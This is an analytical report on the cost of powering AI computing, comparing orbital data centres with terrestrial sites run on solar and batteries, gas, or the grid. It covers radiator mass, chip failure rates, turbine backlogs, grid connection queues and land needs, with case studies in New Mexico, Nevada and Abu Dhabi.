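A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it can only radiate heat as infrared light, which takes large panels. The International Space Station's radiators cover 325 square metres and remove 70 kW, about half the heat from one rack of 72 GB300 accelerators, according to Nishball and colleagues. The radiators cost $340 million to $500 million.

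Forethought replies that the station is a poor guide, because its engineers designed the radiators in the 1990s and had little commercial reason to make them light. The radiators also run very cold, and the heat that a surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Turyshev gives the area needed to remove heat P as

$$A = \frac{P}{\epsilon\,\eta\,\sigma\,T^4 - q}$$

where T is the radiator's temperature, ε is how well its surface radiates, η is the share of its view that is open to space, σ is a physical constant, and q is the heat that each square metre absorbs from the sun, Earth and the rest of the satellite.

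| Radiator | Temperature | Heat removed per square metre | Kilograms per kW of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | About −40°C at the outlet | 215 W | 77 |
| Turyshev | 77°C | 501 W | 10 |
| Forethought, $250 scenario | 20°C | 633 W | 5.7 |
| Forethought, $100 scenario | 40°C | 866 W | 2.8 |

Turyshev's panels are hotter than Forethought's but remove less heat per square metre, mainly because Turyshev's formula counts only one face of the panel. Counting both faces would halve the mass to about 5 kg per kilowatt of heat. But 77°C is probably too hot, because chips slow down at around 83 to 85°C and Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. At 40°C, with both faces counted, Turyshev's panels would weigh about 9 kg per kilowatt.

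That is still over 6 kg more than Forethought's panels at the same temperature, largely because Turyshev allows twice as much mass per square metre. Small meteoroids will puncture some panels, so a large radiator needs separate sections, each with its own valves and pipes. Nobody has flown a radiator as light as Forethought's at this scale.

The cost of underestimating the satellite's mass depends on the launch price. An extra 6.6 kg per kilowatt adds about $0.7 billion per gigawatt at $100 per kilogram, and about $10 billion at $1,500. In Forethought's worst case, where radiators make up 60% of the satellite's mass, the radiators add $3.5 billion at $100 per kilogram, which would make orbit more expensive than the cheapest site on Earth.

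### Chips that nobody can replace

Technicians replace failed chips on Earth, but a chip that fails in orbit is not replaced, and its share of the panels, radiators and launch is wasted. Forethought assumes that 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, so 38% have failed after five years. The rate comes from the Meta cluster described earlier. Counting all 419 of the cluster's hardware failures would give 17% a year, so the 9% presumably includes only those in the accelerators.

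The rate of permanent loss could be lower, because a fault that interrupts a training run does not always destroy the chip. Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6% of accelerators on Earth need hands-on repair each year, which would leave 14 to 27% out of service after five years without repairs. They allow for 20% spare chips in orbit.

Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. That is probably too much, because the loss reaches 38% only at the end. On average over the five years, about 20% of the chips are dead, and 25% more capacity would make up for it. Turyshev uses a formula for this correction:

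$$\Pi = \frac{\lambda T}{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}$$

Here λ is the yearly rate of loss and T is the satellite's planned life. At 10% a year for five years, Π is 1.27, so each unit of computing costs 27% more than it would without failures. At 20% a year, it costs 58% more. Using 25% instead of 38% would cut the cost of Forethought's $100 scenario by about $0.9 billion.

Solar panels offer another small saving. Forethought sizes them about 50% larger than necessary at launch to offset their 8% yearly decline. But if 9% of the chips fail each year, the demand for power falls slightly faster than the supply. An operator who accepted the shrinking computing capacity could leave out the extra panels and save about 6 kg per kilowatt.

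These calculations assume that when one chip fails, the others stay in use. Many AI models run across several chips at once, often all eight in a server. If 9% of chips fail each year, only 2% of eight-chip servers will still have all their chips working after five years. Even if 3% fail each year, only 30% of servers will. The operator therefore needs software that can work around dead chips, or utilisation will fall much faster than the number of working chips.

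A failure in a satellite's pump or steering system can make all its computers useless. On a 120 kW satellite, those computers cost about $3 million. Using smaller satellites limits the loss from each failure but requires more duplicate equipment.

Obsolescence makes this worse, because an owner on Earth can put new chips in an old building. If the best chips improve by 20% a year, Turyshev's penalty rises from 1.27 to 1.93. But most of that increase should not count against orbit, because chips on Earth also become obsolete.

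Radiation is less of a threat at low altitudes. Google exposed one of its machine-learning chips, a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), to a proton beam. According to Forethought, the chip had no permanent failures at 20 times the dose that a shielded satellite would receive in five years at 550 km. Its memory began to show irregularities at 2.7 times the five-year dose. At 800 km, the dose is roughly 7 to 13 times higher, so the memory could reach that point within two years.

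Radiation also flips bits in memory. Error correction fixes nearly all of these errors, but Forethought estimates that 0.01 to 0.1 per accelerator per year go uncorrected. A cluster the size of Meta's would have an uncorrected error every 5 to 53 hours. Meta's cluster had hardware failures more often than that on Earth, one every three hours. Nishball and colleagues are more cautious and assume that radiation keeps chips out of service 5% of the time.

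### Links to the ground and between satellites

A laser link to the ground works only when a station is in view and the sky is clear. Turyshev considers a link with a peak speed of 200 gigabits per second and a station in view 20% of the time. With clouds and other losses included, its average speed is about 26 gigabits per second. For a 1 MW satellite running at 80% utilisation, the link can carry 14.8 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing.

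Text needs far less. Nishball and colleagues report that a B300 can produce about 5,100 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 40 megabytes per kilowatt-hour, less than 1% of what the link can carry. Long documents and video need more, and work that constantly reads from databases on Earth could exceed the link's capacity. Passing a query between several satellites can also add 30 to 80 milliseconds in each direction. This delay matters for some services but makes little difference to a chatbot that takes seconds to answer.

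Large training runs also need very fast links between satellites. Forethought puts today's commercial links at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, orders of magnitude too slow. Google proposes flying satellites a kilometre or less apart, where each pair of transceivers might carry 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits per second. The satellites would have to hold formation and aim their lasers very precisely. Starcloud proposes to avoid the problem by docking modules of about 40 MW to a single structure, which would require assembly in space on a scale that nobody has attempted.

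Until one of these approaches works, satellites are better suited to inference, where each query can run separately. Turyshev thinks the best early uses are processing data that satellites collect themselves, such as discarding cloudy images before sending the rest to Earth, and adding computers to communications satellites that already need power, steering and ground links.

### What companies have filed and flown

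SpaceX has the largest plan. The US Federal Communications Commission's notice *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to operate up to one million satellites. The US government authorised them on 25 November, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026).

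SpaceX calls the project Starmind. Its satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Radiation doses are much higher in the upper part of that range, as described above.

SpaceX says in its prospectus that deployment could begin "as early as 2028", while Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* says the first satellite is to deploy by 2033. According to TechTarget, SpaceX also warns investors in the prospectus that the project "may not achieve commercial viability".

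The prospectus sets a long-term goal of launching 100 GW of computing a year, with a total mass of about a million tonnes. That is 10 kg per kilowatt, the same as Musk's figure. Turyshev's lowest estimate is 34 kg per kilowatt, which would bring the total to 3.4 million tonnes.

Nvidia is adapting its main data centre products for these satellites. On 1 December 2026, it announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Other companies' satellites may use it too (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Nishball and colleagues had expected satellites to carry smaller, specialised chips instead.

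Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has applied to operate up to 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise. Other companies have flown small systems. Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025 and used it to train a language model the following month, which required no links between satellites. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in orbit and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Lonestar Data Holdings says it has launched four single-server data centres, two of them to the Moon.

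Google had planned to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027, but it launched one early, on 1 October 2026. The satellite carries four TPUs and flew on a Falcon 9 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google will run experiments on it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure, Google taking the data*). Google can use the satellite to learn how the chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, but it needs at least two satellites to test the fast links between them that its design depends on.

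## The cost of waiting for power

At a rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour, a data centre with 100,000 H100 accelerators earns about $2.1 billion a year (100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40). In south-eastern Colorado, gas power for that site costs $115 per MWh less than all-DC solar power with batteries, which saves about $100 million a year. But if the gas plant takes two years longer to build, the owner loses $4.2 billion of rent. Discounted at 7%, 25 years of that saving is worth about $1.2 billion, or roughly seven months of rent.

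### Speed-adjusted cost

Newkirk and colleagues combine the two effects by adding the value of lost computing (VLC) to the LCOE. The loss in year t is

$$VLC_t = H_t \times N \times p$$

where H is the number of hours the site spends waiting for power that year, N is the number of GPUs and p is the rental price of a GPU-hour. The speed-adjusted cost is then

$$LCOE_{adj} = \frac{\sum_t (C_t + VLC_t)/(1+r)^{t+0.5}}{\sum_t E_t/(1+r)^{t+0.5}}$$

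C, E and r mean the same as in the ordinary LCOE, and the extra half-year places each year's costs in the middle of the year. E is zero until the site opens, so a late start increases the numerator and reduces the denominator.

The result depends mainly on how long each supply takes to build.

| Supply | Assumed time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries | 24 months | An estimate by Baranko and colleagues, checked with industry experts |
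| Gas | About 48 months | 36 months for the turbine to arrive, then the last 30% of construction |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region | Median time for power plants that joined the grid from 2018 to 2023 |

At the Colorado site, these times reverse the order of the costs.

| Supply | LCOE per MWh | Speed-adjusted cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, all DC | $288 | $731 |
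| Solar and batteries, AC | $374 | $819 |
| Gas with diesel backup | $173 | $1,260 |

The adjusted figures are useful only for comparing options, since nobody pays $1,260 per MWh for power. They also include the first two years, when no option is ready. Newkirk and colleagues point out that this shared wait has little effect on the ranking. It widens the gap between solar and gas, because a gas plant that starts later has fewer years of output to spread the same loss over. If the count starts on the day the solar site could open, all-DC solar costs $288 per MWh and gas about $680, a gap of roughly $390 instead of $529.

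### Where solar comes out cheapest

All-DC solar has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of the locations Newkirk and colleagues modelled, and the grid has the lowest in the other 15%. If a gas plant could be running in three years instead of four, solar would be cheapest on this measure in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. Gas would then be cheapest in the upper Midwest, the Appalachians and the Pacific Northwest, which have poor sunshine and, in many places, slow grid connections.

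These percentages are shares of land, not of data centres, so a hexagon of empty Nevada desert counts as much as one in northern Virginia, where there are already many data centres.

The grid is the better choice where power is cheap and connections are quick. In East Texas and Georgia, industrial power costs less than $60 per MWh and a connection takes three years. The grid is also better in Maine, where power is moderately priced, because the state has the fastest connections in the country and little sun. Upstate New York is almost as cloudy, but solar is the better choice there because the wait for a connection is longer.

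Newkirk and colleagues also calculate the value of a GPU-hour at which solar and the grid tie. The median is $1.61, but the figure is below $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in the cloudiest. Solar's lead over gas depends much less on this value. By their figures for Colorado, solar and gas would tie only if a GPU-hour were worth about 43 cents.

### When the chips arrive

Newkirk and colleagues say that the formula's starting date is only a convenience, and that no operator would buy 100,000 GPUs on the first day and store them until the power comes on. Only the difference between opening dates matters, provided that the chips are available by the earliest one. If the chips arrive after three years, a solar site that is ready after two sits idle for a year. Its lead over a four-year gas plant falls from two years to one, and its lead over a three-year grid connection disappears. A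 late building would have the same effect.

A bigger problem is that an owner who expects to wait can also buy the chips and the building later. Until the site opens, that owner loses the rent but avoids those costs. At the prices IREN pays, the computers and building for one H100 cost very roughly $1.03 an hour. Subtracting that from the $2.40 rent leaves a loss of $1.37 an hour, which is below the median tie of $1.61, so the grid would be cheaper than solar in more than half of the country. At October's rent of $2.74, the loss is $1.71 an hour, and solar is still cheaper in slightly more than half.

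The next table applies this to West Texas, where all-DC solar costs $270 per MWh and grid power costs $55. The last column shows how much longer the grid connection could take than solar before the two options cost the same.

| Value of a lost GPU-hour | Loss per year for 100,000 GPUs | Extra wait at which grid and solar tie |
|---|---|---|
| $2.40, rent in Newkirk and colleagues | $2.1 billion | 13 months |
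| $2.74, rent in October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 months |
| $1.37, the $2.40 rent minus chips and building | $1.2 billion | 23 months |
| $1.71, the October rent minus chips and building | $1.5 billion | 19 months |

Solar therefore needs a head start of one to two years to beat the Texas grid, depending on whether the owner has already committed to the chips, as some have. A company that signed a purchase contract before its site fell behind schedule loses the full rent unless it can put the chips in another data centre with spare power. It then loses only the cost of renting that space.

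### What the rent measures

A developer choosing a power supply in December 2026 needs to know what GPU-hours will be worth from 2028 to 2031. Today's rental price is a good guide to what one more GPU-hour is worth now, but rents can change a lot within a few years. H100 rents more than halved between late 2023 and late 2025 before recovering. Newkirk and colleagues tested values from $1 to $4 per GPU-hour.

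The rent also depends on what other developers do. When power is scarce, a site that has it can earn far more than its chips cost, so opening early is very profitable. If chips are scarce instead, an early site has to outbid others for them, and chip makers can take much of the profit by raising prices. The site then mostly uses chips that would have been used elsewhere, so it adds little to the world's computing, though its owner may still gain.

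If many developers found a faster way to get power, the shortage would ease and opening early would be worth less. So the $2.1 billion is a fair estimate for one site that opens a year early while the others wait, but too high if the whole industry speeds up. It could be too low for a company training frontier models that are worth more to it than the rent.

### Turbine deliveries in 2026

Newkirk and colleagues allow four years for gas, which looks optimistic for a developer ordering a large turbine today. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Construction would take about another year after delivery, so such a plant would start running in 2032 at the earliest. Siemens Energy's backlog was close to 70 GW in August, with waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog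 nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates a longer turbine wait of six years. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) reports that the firm put global turbine orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW. With that wait, a new gas plant would take about seven years.

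*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production and that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market. Demand may absorb the added supply, though. Siemens Energy said in November that high demand could last through 2035, according to Penrod's later article, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*.

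The three-year case, in which solar's share falls to 55%, therefore applies mostly to developers who already hold a place in the queue or can find a used turbine. Newkirk and colleagues say it requires either getting a turbine well ahead of schedule or overlapping delivery and construction almost perfectly. A developer who places a new order in late 2026 is closer to the case in which solar wins 85% of locations, or to one even less favourable to gas.

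### Queues for generators and queues for data centres

The grid times are less certain because Newkirk and colleagues had no systematic data on how long large customers wait. They instead used the time from a power plant's first request to its first commercial operation, counting only plants that were completed. That time includes building the plant, which a data centre doesn't have to do, so the estimates are too long for a data centre. But most of the period was before the rush to build AI data centres, and the growth in demand since then may make the estimates too short.

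The size of a queue is also a poor guide to the wait. After the utility Ohio Power introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money, its pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW because many projects were not ready to pay for their place, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Removing those projects should help the rest, but BloombergNEF finds that most policies to speed up connections are too new to measure their effect on waiting times. There is not yet evidence that a new process in Texas, which studies requests in batches, helps.

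Ohio's experience suggests that a serious developer could get connected sooner than the queue implies. Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary argue in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (2026) that the grid can be fast enough, as well as cleaner and cheaper than private gas plants. If reforms cut the typical four-year wait for a connection to three years, the grid would match or beat solar in places with Texas's prices. But the $55 excludes any new substations and lines the data centre has to pay for.

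### Building gigawatts of solar in two years

Build times for ordinary solar farms give some support to the 24-month figure for solar. A designer of such systems told Newkirk and colleagues that a large plant with batteries takes 18 months on average, and between 16 and 24 in most cases. A storage expert estimated that existing suppliers would take about 12 months to deliver the cathode material for a large battery order. If export restrictions forced buyers to set up a new supply chain, production would take 18 to 36 months to start.

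An off-grid AI site is much larger than a typical solar farm. At the proportions of the southern California design, 100,000 GPUs need about 900 MW of panels, covering roughly 6 square miles. A data centre with a steady load of 1 GW would need about 9 GW of panels on nearly 60 square miles, more than twice the land area of Manhattan. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can acquire land without delay, and they don't model how permitting times vary between places. Although they find that the price of land hardly matters, a year spent acquiring it from dozens of owners would matter.

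In Colorado, a one-year delay would raise the speed-adjusted cost of all-DC solar from $731 to about $1,000 per MWh, still less than the $1,260 for gas. The same delay would eliminate solar's advantage over a grid connection that takes three years.

The need for a proven design could also cause delays. According to Reinhardt, data-centre operators have always had firm power from utilities and will want "ironclad evidence" before relying on the sun. He estimates that a 500 MW off-grid site would cost $25 billion to $30 billion including computers, too much for any equipment maker to build as a test. He proposes six test stages that use real computers. If each took four months, these stages alone would take two years.

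A developer in a hurry would also probably choose AC equipment. At $330 per MWh for AC solar in West Texas, grid power could arrive 17 months after solar, instead of 13, and still break even with it.

Developers' choices are evidence against the two-year assumption. They have strong reasons to hurry, and most of those who build their own power choose gas. BloombergNEF finds that renewables have played an "extremely limited role" on site because they need more land and are harder to run on demand. MATR's *Why batteries, not gas plants, should be data centers’ first choice* (2026) reports that 90 GW of on-site gas generators have been proposed for American data centres. Habit may explain some of the preference for gas, and many of the proposals will never be built. But if solar were reliably two years faster than gas, a few large off-grid solar sites should have opened by now.

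### Temporary turbines

Newkirk and colleagues compare four supplies, each used alone for the life of the site. A developer can also use one supply to start early and another for the long term. BloombergNEF reports that many on-site gas plants are meant to run only until a grid connection is ready.

Temporary power can be worth buying even when it is very expensive. An H100 and its cooling use about 1 kW on average, so if the chip rents for $2.40 an hour, its owner could pay up to $2,400 per MWh before it made sense to turn it off. If the owner could have delayed buying the chips and building until later, the limit is still about $1,370 per MWh. Small gas plants produce power for $250 to $300 per MWh, although power from a turbine rented for only two years would probably cost more.

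Suppose a West Texas site opens in two years, running on rented turbines at $600 per MWh, and gets its grid connection two years after that. The temporary power costs about $860 million more than two years of grid power. All-DC solar costs about $2.2 billion more than the grid over 25 years. Renting turbines and then switching to the grid is therefore more than $1.3 billion cheaper than solar, and the site opens on the same day either way.

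This works only if the developer can find the turbines and get an air-quality permit to run them continuously. Newkirk and colleagues expect the supply of rental turbines and spare grid capacity to run out as more data centres are built. The turbines may also stay longer than planned. BloombergNEF warns that once a plant is paid for, its owner may find it cheaper to keep running it, which would prolong the use of fossil fuel. It estimates that all the on-site gas plants announced for American data centres would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total.

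### Batteries and a flexible grid connection

A grid that can't supply another 131 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year may have plenty to spare at most other times. Under a flexible, or non-firm, connection, the data centre agrees to draw less when the grid is short of power, so it may not have to wait for new lines and power plants. Batteries let it do this without stopping the computers. They charge when power is plentiful and run the site during the peak.

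Running the whole 131 MW design load for four hours takes 524 MWh of batteries, which cost about $141 million at $269 per kWh, the installed American price used earlier. That is less than 25 days of rent for 100,000 H100s, or about 43 days if the owner could have delayed buying the chips and building. A battery that brings the connection forward by two months therefore pays for itself. Spread over 13 years, the battery's cost adds about $19 per MWh to the cost of power, so power at the West Texas site would cost around $74 per MWh instead of $270 for all-DC solar.

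A study by Princeton University's ZERO Lab and the software firms Camus Energy and encoord found that data centres with their own turbines, solar panels or batteries can connect to the grid sooner because they put less stress on it in emergencies, according to Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. pv magazine USA's *The battery linchpin* (2026) describes a large battery project designed specifically to speed up a customer's connection, and reports that federal regulators have started work on rules for connecting large loads.

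Utilities can install the batteries too. In *The Storage Solution*, a report from Georgetown and Duke universities, Burnand and Hitchcock (2026) write that storage can add capacity quickly without new power plants or transmission lines, and can replace polluting backup generators. For states where one utility both generates and delivers power, they suggest a tariff under which large customers bring their own new clean energy. For states where separate companies generate and deliver power, they suggest that the state set storage targets and buy batteries in stages as new data centres arrive.

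Slowing the computers costs even less than adding batteries because it needs no new equipment, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *America may not need massive energy build out power AI revolution* points out. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) summarises a Duke study which found that even modest cuts in data centres' electricity use at peak hours could greatly reduce the need for new generating capacity. An owner whose chips are fully booked loses some rent during those hours, but far less than by waiting another year for power.

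Batteries are poorly suited to long power shortages. Running the site for 24 hours instead of four would take about $850 million of batteries, equal to almost five months of rent, and a winter cold spell can last for days. A generator covers long shortages more cheaply, and some developers are buying both. *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* (Chediak, 2026) quotes a storage company executive who says that projects combining batteries with gas are among the fastest-growing parts of the company's business. A battery also can't help where the local line is full at all hours, because it could never charge.

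## Where to put the computers

A site for solar-powered computing needs reliable sunshine, land, cooling, fibre, workers and a local government willing to approve it. The table shows the estimated cost of a site being poor in each respect, for a steady load of 1 GW at 7% interest over 20 years.

| Difference between two sites | Approximate cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Worst five days of the year: northern California instead of western Colorado | $400 |
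| One year's delay in opening | $100 to $180 |
| 300 miles of new power line | $10 |
| A hotter climate, where cooling adds another 10% to the computing load | $9 |
| Land at $24,000 an acre instead of free land | $5 |
| 300 miles of new fibre on each of two routes | Under $1 |

The first row compares two of Newkirk and colleagues' sites with equal annual sunshine, each running on solar and batteries in 99% of hours. Backup generators would narrow the gap between the two sites. The cost of delay is based on the lost rent from about 760,000 H100s, the number that 1 GW can power at 1.31 kW each. At $2.40 an hour per chip, they would earn $16 billion a year. The lower figure for delay subtracts the cost of chips and buildings that the owner could buy later. The prices of $3 million a mile for the power line and $100,000 a mile for fibre are round assumptions.

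Weather and delay each add far more to the cost than the other four factors in the table combined. A developer should therefore choose the site with reliable winter sun where construction can start soonest, even if land and cooling cost more there.

### Moving data instead of power

Sunny, empty land is often far from the people who use AI, so a developer has to move either electricity to the computers or data to the users. Text needs very little network capacity. At the 40 megabytes per kilowatt-hour calculated earlier for a B300, a 1 GW data centre would send out about 90 gigabits per second. One wavelength of laser light in a modern long-distance fibre can carry 400 gigabits per second, and each fibre carries many wavelengths. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, would take about 80 minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second. Video needs far more capacity, but adding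 fibres to a cable is cheap.

The 300-mile power line would cost about $900 million, 15 times as much as both fibre routes. It would also need batteries at the solar end. Without them, the line would have to carry several gigawatts at midday to deliver an average of 1 GW, and would carry nothing at night. An AI company could still afford the extra $10 per MWh. The bigger drawback is how long the line would take to build, because a large power line needs permits, as well as land from many owners, while fibre can often follow an existing road or railway.

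Distance also slows each answer slightly. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so 4,000 km of cable between Nevada and the East Coast adds 20 milliseconds in each direction. A chatbot's users would not notice, but a program that makes 100 requests, one after another, to a database on the East Coast would take four seconds longer. Keeping a copy of the database beside the computers avoids this delay, unless the law or the database's owner forbids it.

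Training suits remote sites best, as long as the chips for one run stay together. Newkirk and colleagues point out that a run lasts months and needs a lot of processing afterwards, so locating it in a sunny region does not reduce performance.

Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data centre company Crusoe, expects smaller data centres near users to complement the gigawatt sites as people use AI more widely. He thinks solar and batteries suit those smaller sites well, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. A 1 MW site needs about 25 acres of panels, which a developer can find at the edge of many towns.

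### Cooling, water and workers

A hot climate adds less to the cost than the table suggests, because cooling demand peaks on sunny afternoons, when an overbuilt solar plant has surplus power. The battery still has to run the cooling through warm nights.

Water is harder to price. Cooling by evaporating water uses less electricity than running chillers, but the best solar sites are usually dry. Newkirk and colleagues choose the most energy-efficient cooling system for each location, so a desert site that avoids using water may need more power than they assume. Google has accepted that trade-off at its Meitner site in the Texas Panhandle. Air cooling will limit water use there to small needs such as restrooms, according to Intersect (2026), the energy developer Google bought in March.

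Labour is mostly a problem during construction. For Meitner, Google is building an 800-acre housing complex for up to 3,500 workers in a neighbouring county. In Pima County, Arizona, the developer Beale expects the first phase of its project to need 3,000 construction workers but only 180 permanent staff, according to BIC Magazine. A remote site therefore has to house thousands of workers for a few years, but far fewer once construction ends.

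### Land for one gigawatt

Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt, so 6 GW of panels would cover about 25,000 acres, or 39 square miles. The 9 GW design described earlier would cover 59 square miles.

Real plants use similar amounts of land. According to SceneNow's *World's Largest Solar & Battery Storage Project Launches in Abu Dhabi*, the Al Dhafra project in Abu Dhabi spans about 90 square kilometres, which works out to 4.3 acres per megawatt. The Copper Mountain plant in Nevada has 802 MW on 4,000 acres, or 5 acres per megawatt, according to the Mojave Project's *Transforming the Desert*.

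Nevada, Arizona and New Mexico together cover about 345,000 square miles. A 59-square-mile site would take less than 0.02% of that, and sites for 100 GW of computing would take about 1.7%. Much of the area is mountainous, military, tribal or protected, so the sites would take a larger share of the usable land. Near Copper Mountain, for example, solar plants border a desert tortoise conservation area of 87,310 acres, which is more than three times the land needed for 6 GW of panels.

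Land is a minor cost. Investors paid $51 million for 2,100 acres in Tonopah, Arizona, west of Phoenix, according to AZ Central's *A $25 billion data center is slated for this tiny Arizona community* (2025). At that price, about $24,000 an acre, 25,000 acres would cost $610 million. That is 7.5% of the cost of the panels and batteries, and about as much as the site's chips would earn in two weeks. Land keeps its value, so the owner's only lasting cost is the interest, about $5 per MWh. Remote desert should be much cheaper. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, land costs would have to rise sixfold to matter as much as battery maintenance.

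Finding enough land in one place is harder than paying for it. The buyers in Tonopah say their 2,100-acre site can accommodate more than 1 GW, but it would hold only about 500 MW of panels, enough for a steady load of 84 MW. To power itself, a data centre campus of ordinary size therefore needs tens of thousands of acres near its own site, often from dozens of private owners or from the federal government, which owns about 80% of Nevada.

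Finding a site could be easier where one landowner holds a very large area. The US Army has proposed a 3 GW data centre complex at Fort Bliss, a base of about 1.1 million acres around El Paso. Solar panels for that load would cover about 75,000 acres, or 7% of the base, though the Army needs much of its land for training. Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the complex would use more electricity than all 460,000 of El Paso Electric's customers combined, and that questions about its water use and air pollution remain unanswered.

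### Local consent and law

Laws and local politics affect where developers can build quickly. Cleanview finds that five states account for 83% of the proposed on-site generating capacity for American data centres. Those states tend to be near major gas fields and have rules that favour fast development. A developer could choose a cloudier state over one with excellent sunshine if permits in the sunnier state are slow.

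New Mexico changed its law in 2025 to allow microgrids, small power networks that can run separately from the public grid. *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzmán, 2026) describes how legislators added the change to a broader bill at the end of the session. A lobbyist for one of the developers of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre AI campus, had told them that the company's work was "focused on solar power generation". Oracle, which is building the campus with OpenAI, has since made a large deal for Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which usually run on natural gas. Representative Kristina Ortez, who co-wrote the broader bill, said she felt "hoodwinked".

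Project Jupiter's campus could not have held enough solar panels even if the plan for solar had been sincere, since 1,400 acres of panels could support only about 56 MW of computing. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the project's planned $165 billion would pay for more than 3 GW. In September 2026 Oracle asked for proposals for 2 GW of solar, wind and other renewable power for its New Mexico data centres (Norman, 2026, *Oracle seeks 2GW of renewables for New Mexico data centre complex*). Those plants would probably generate well under 1 GW on average.

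Local governments can be easier to persuade than residents. Deceleration reports that the county commissioners approved Project Jupiter's incentives by four votes to one, and Converge Digest reports that the developers set aside more than $300 million for payments to the county. That is less than a week of rent for 3 GW of H100s, so a developer can afford to pay generously for local support. But money may not satisfy people who object to the water use, the pollution or the way the project won approval.

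SpaceX has proposed a $50 billion data centre near Willcox, Arizona. A utility executive told Davis that it would rely largely on solar and wind (*SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says*). Opponents want permits delayed and enforceable commitments to renewable energy. After Project Jupiter, they have good reason to ask for those commitments in writing. A data centre in orbit would avoid local opposition, but at present launch prices a developer could offer a county a great deal of money and still spend less than it would in space.

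### Crusoe and Redwood in Nevada

The best-known working example is in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials started running modular data centres on solar power and second-hand electric-car batteries in June 2025. Redwood Materials says they built the system in just under four months. According to Crusoe (2026), the system had 99.2% operational availability over its first seven months, and the company's cloud service maintained 99.9% with the grid as backup.

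Seven months is about 5,100 hours, so 99.2% leaves about 41 hours without power from the system. If both percentages refer to the same site and period, the grid covered about 36 of those hours. That would be less than 1% of the energy, but neither company has published the grid's actual share. "Operational availability" could also mean only that the equipment was working, whatever its power source.

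Data Center Frontier's *Redwood and Crusoe Power AI with Circular Energy* describes a system with 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of batteries. Latitude Media describes the original data centre as a 1 MW proof of concept with two modules. For that load, the system has twice the solar capacity of Ember's model and almost four times the storage, so it should rarely need the grid.

According to Crusoe's own announcement, however, there were four modules at the start. Crusoe plans to have 24, and pv magazine puts the total demand of all 24 at 20 MW, so four would draw about 3.3 MW at full load. At a capacity factor of 20%, 12 MW of panels would average 2.4 MW. If the four modules ran near full load, the grid or another source must have supplied more than a quarter of their energy.

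Redwood's chief executive, JB Straubel, says the expansion to 20 MW will use "the same energy infrastructure". If that includes the panels, they will supply only about an eighth of the energy, and the batteries could run the full load for little more than three hours. The expanded site would then be mainly a grid-connected data centre with a large battery. That may be a good way to get more computing from a limited grid connection, but it is not evidence that solar and batteries can run 24 modules.

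The Nevada project shows that a small solar data centre can open within months. Fierce Network explains that such systems can use low-voltage transformers, which avoids the shortage of high-voltage equipment. A gigawatt site has to carry power across dozens of square miles, so it can't avoid high-voltage equipment this way.

### Abu Dhabi's gigawatt

Al Dhafra is closer to the scale that large AI companies want. Its 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries will cost $6.1 billion, according to *Masdar reaches financial close on 'round-the-clock' hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS* (Norman, 2026). That is $6,100 per kilowatt of steady power, about a fifth less than the $7,575 estimated earlier.

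Masdar broke ground in October 2025 and expects the plant to start operating in 2027. In July 2026 it completed the financing, with $5.1 billion of loans and $1 billion of its own money. MEED's *Masdar reaches financial close on world-first 24/7 solar project* (2026) says 13 local and international banks provided the loans. Masdar first chose the Chinese company CATL to supply all the batteries, but has since given the work to BYD and Sungrow. Sungrow (2026) announced its 7.5 GWh contract only in May, which suggests a developer can still order gigawatt-hours of batteries about a year before it needs them.

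The loans show that banks consider the technology safe enough to finance about 84% of a very large project. But Masdar is developing the project with the state-owned Emirates Water and Electricity Company, which buys power from many other plants, so a cloudy week in Abu Dhabi would not leave customers without power. Executives of both companies have linked the project to AI, but neither company has announced an agreement to supply a data centre.

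### Other sites in the Southwest

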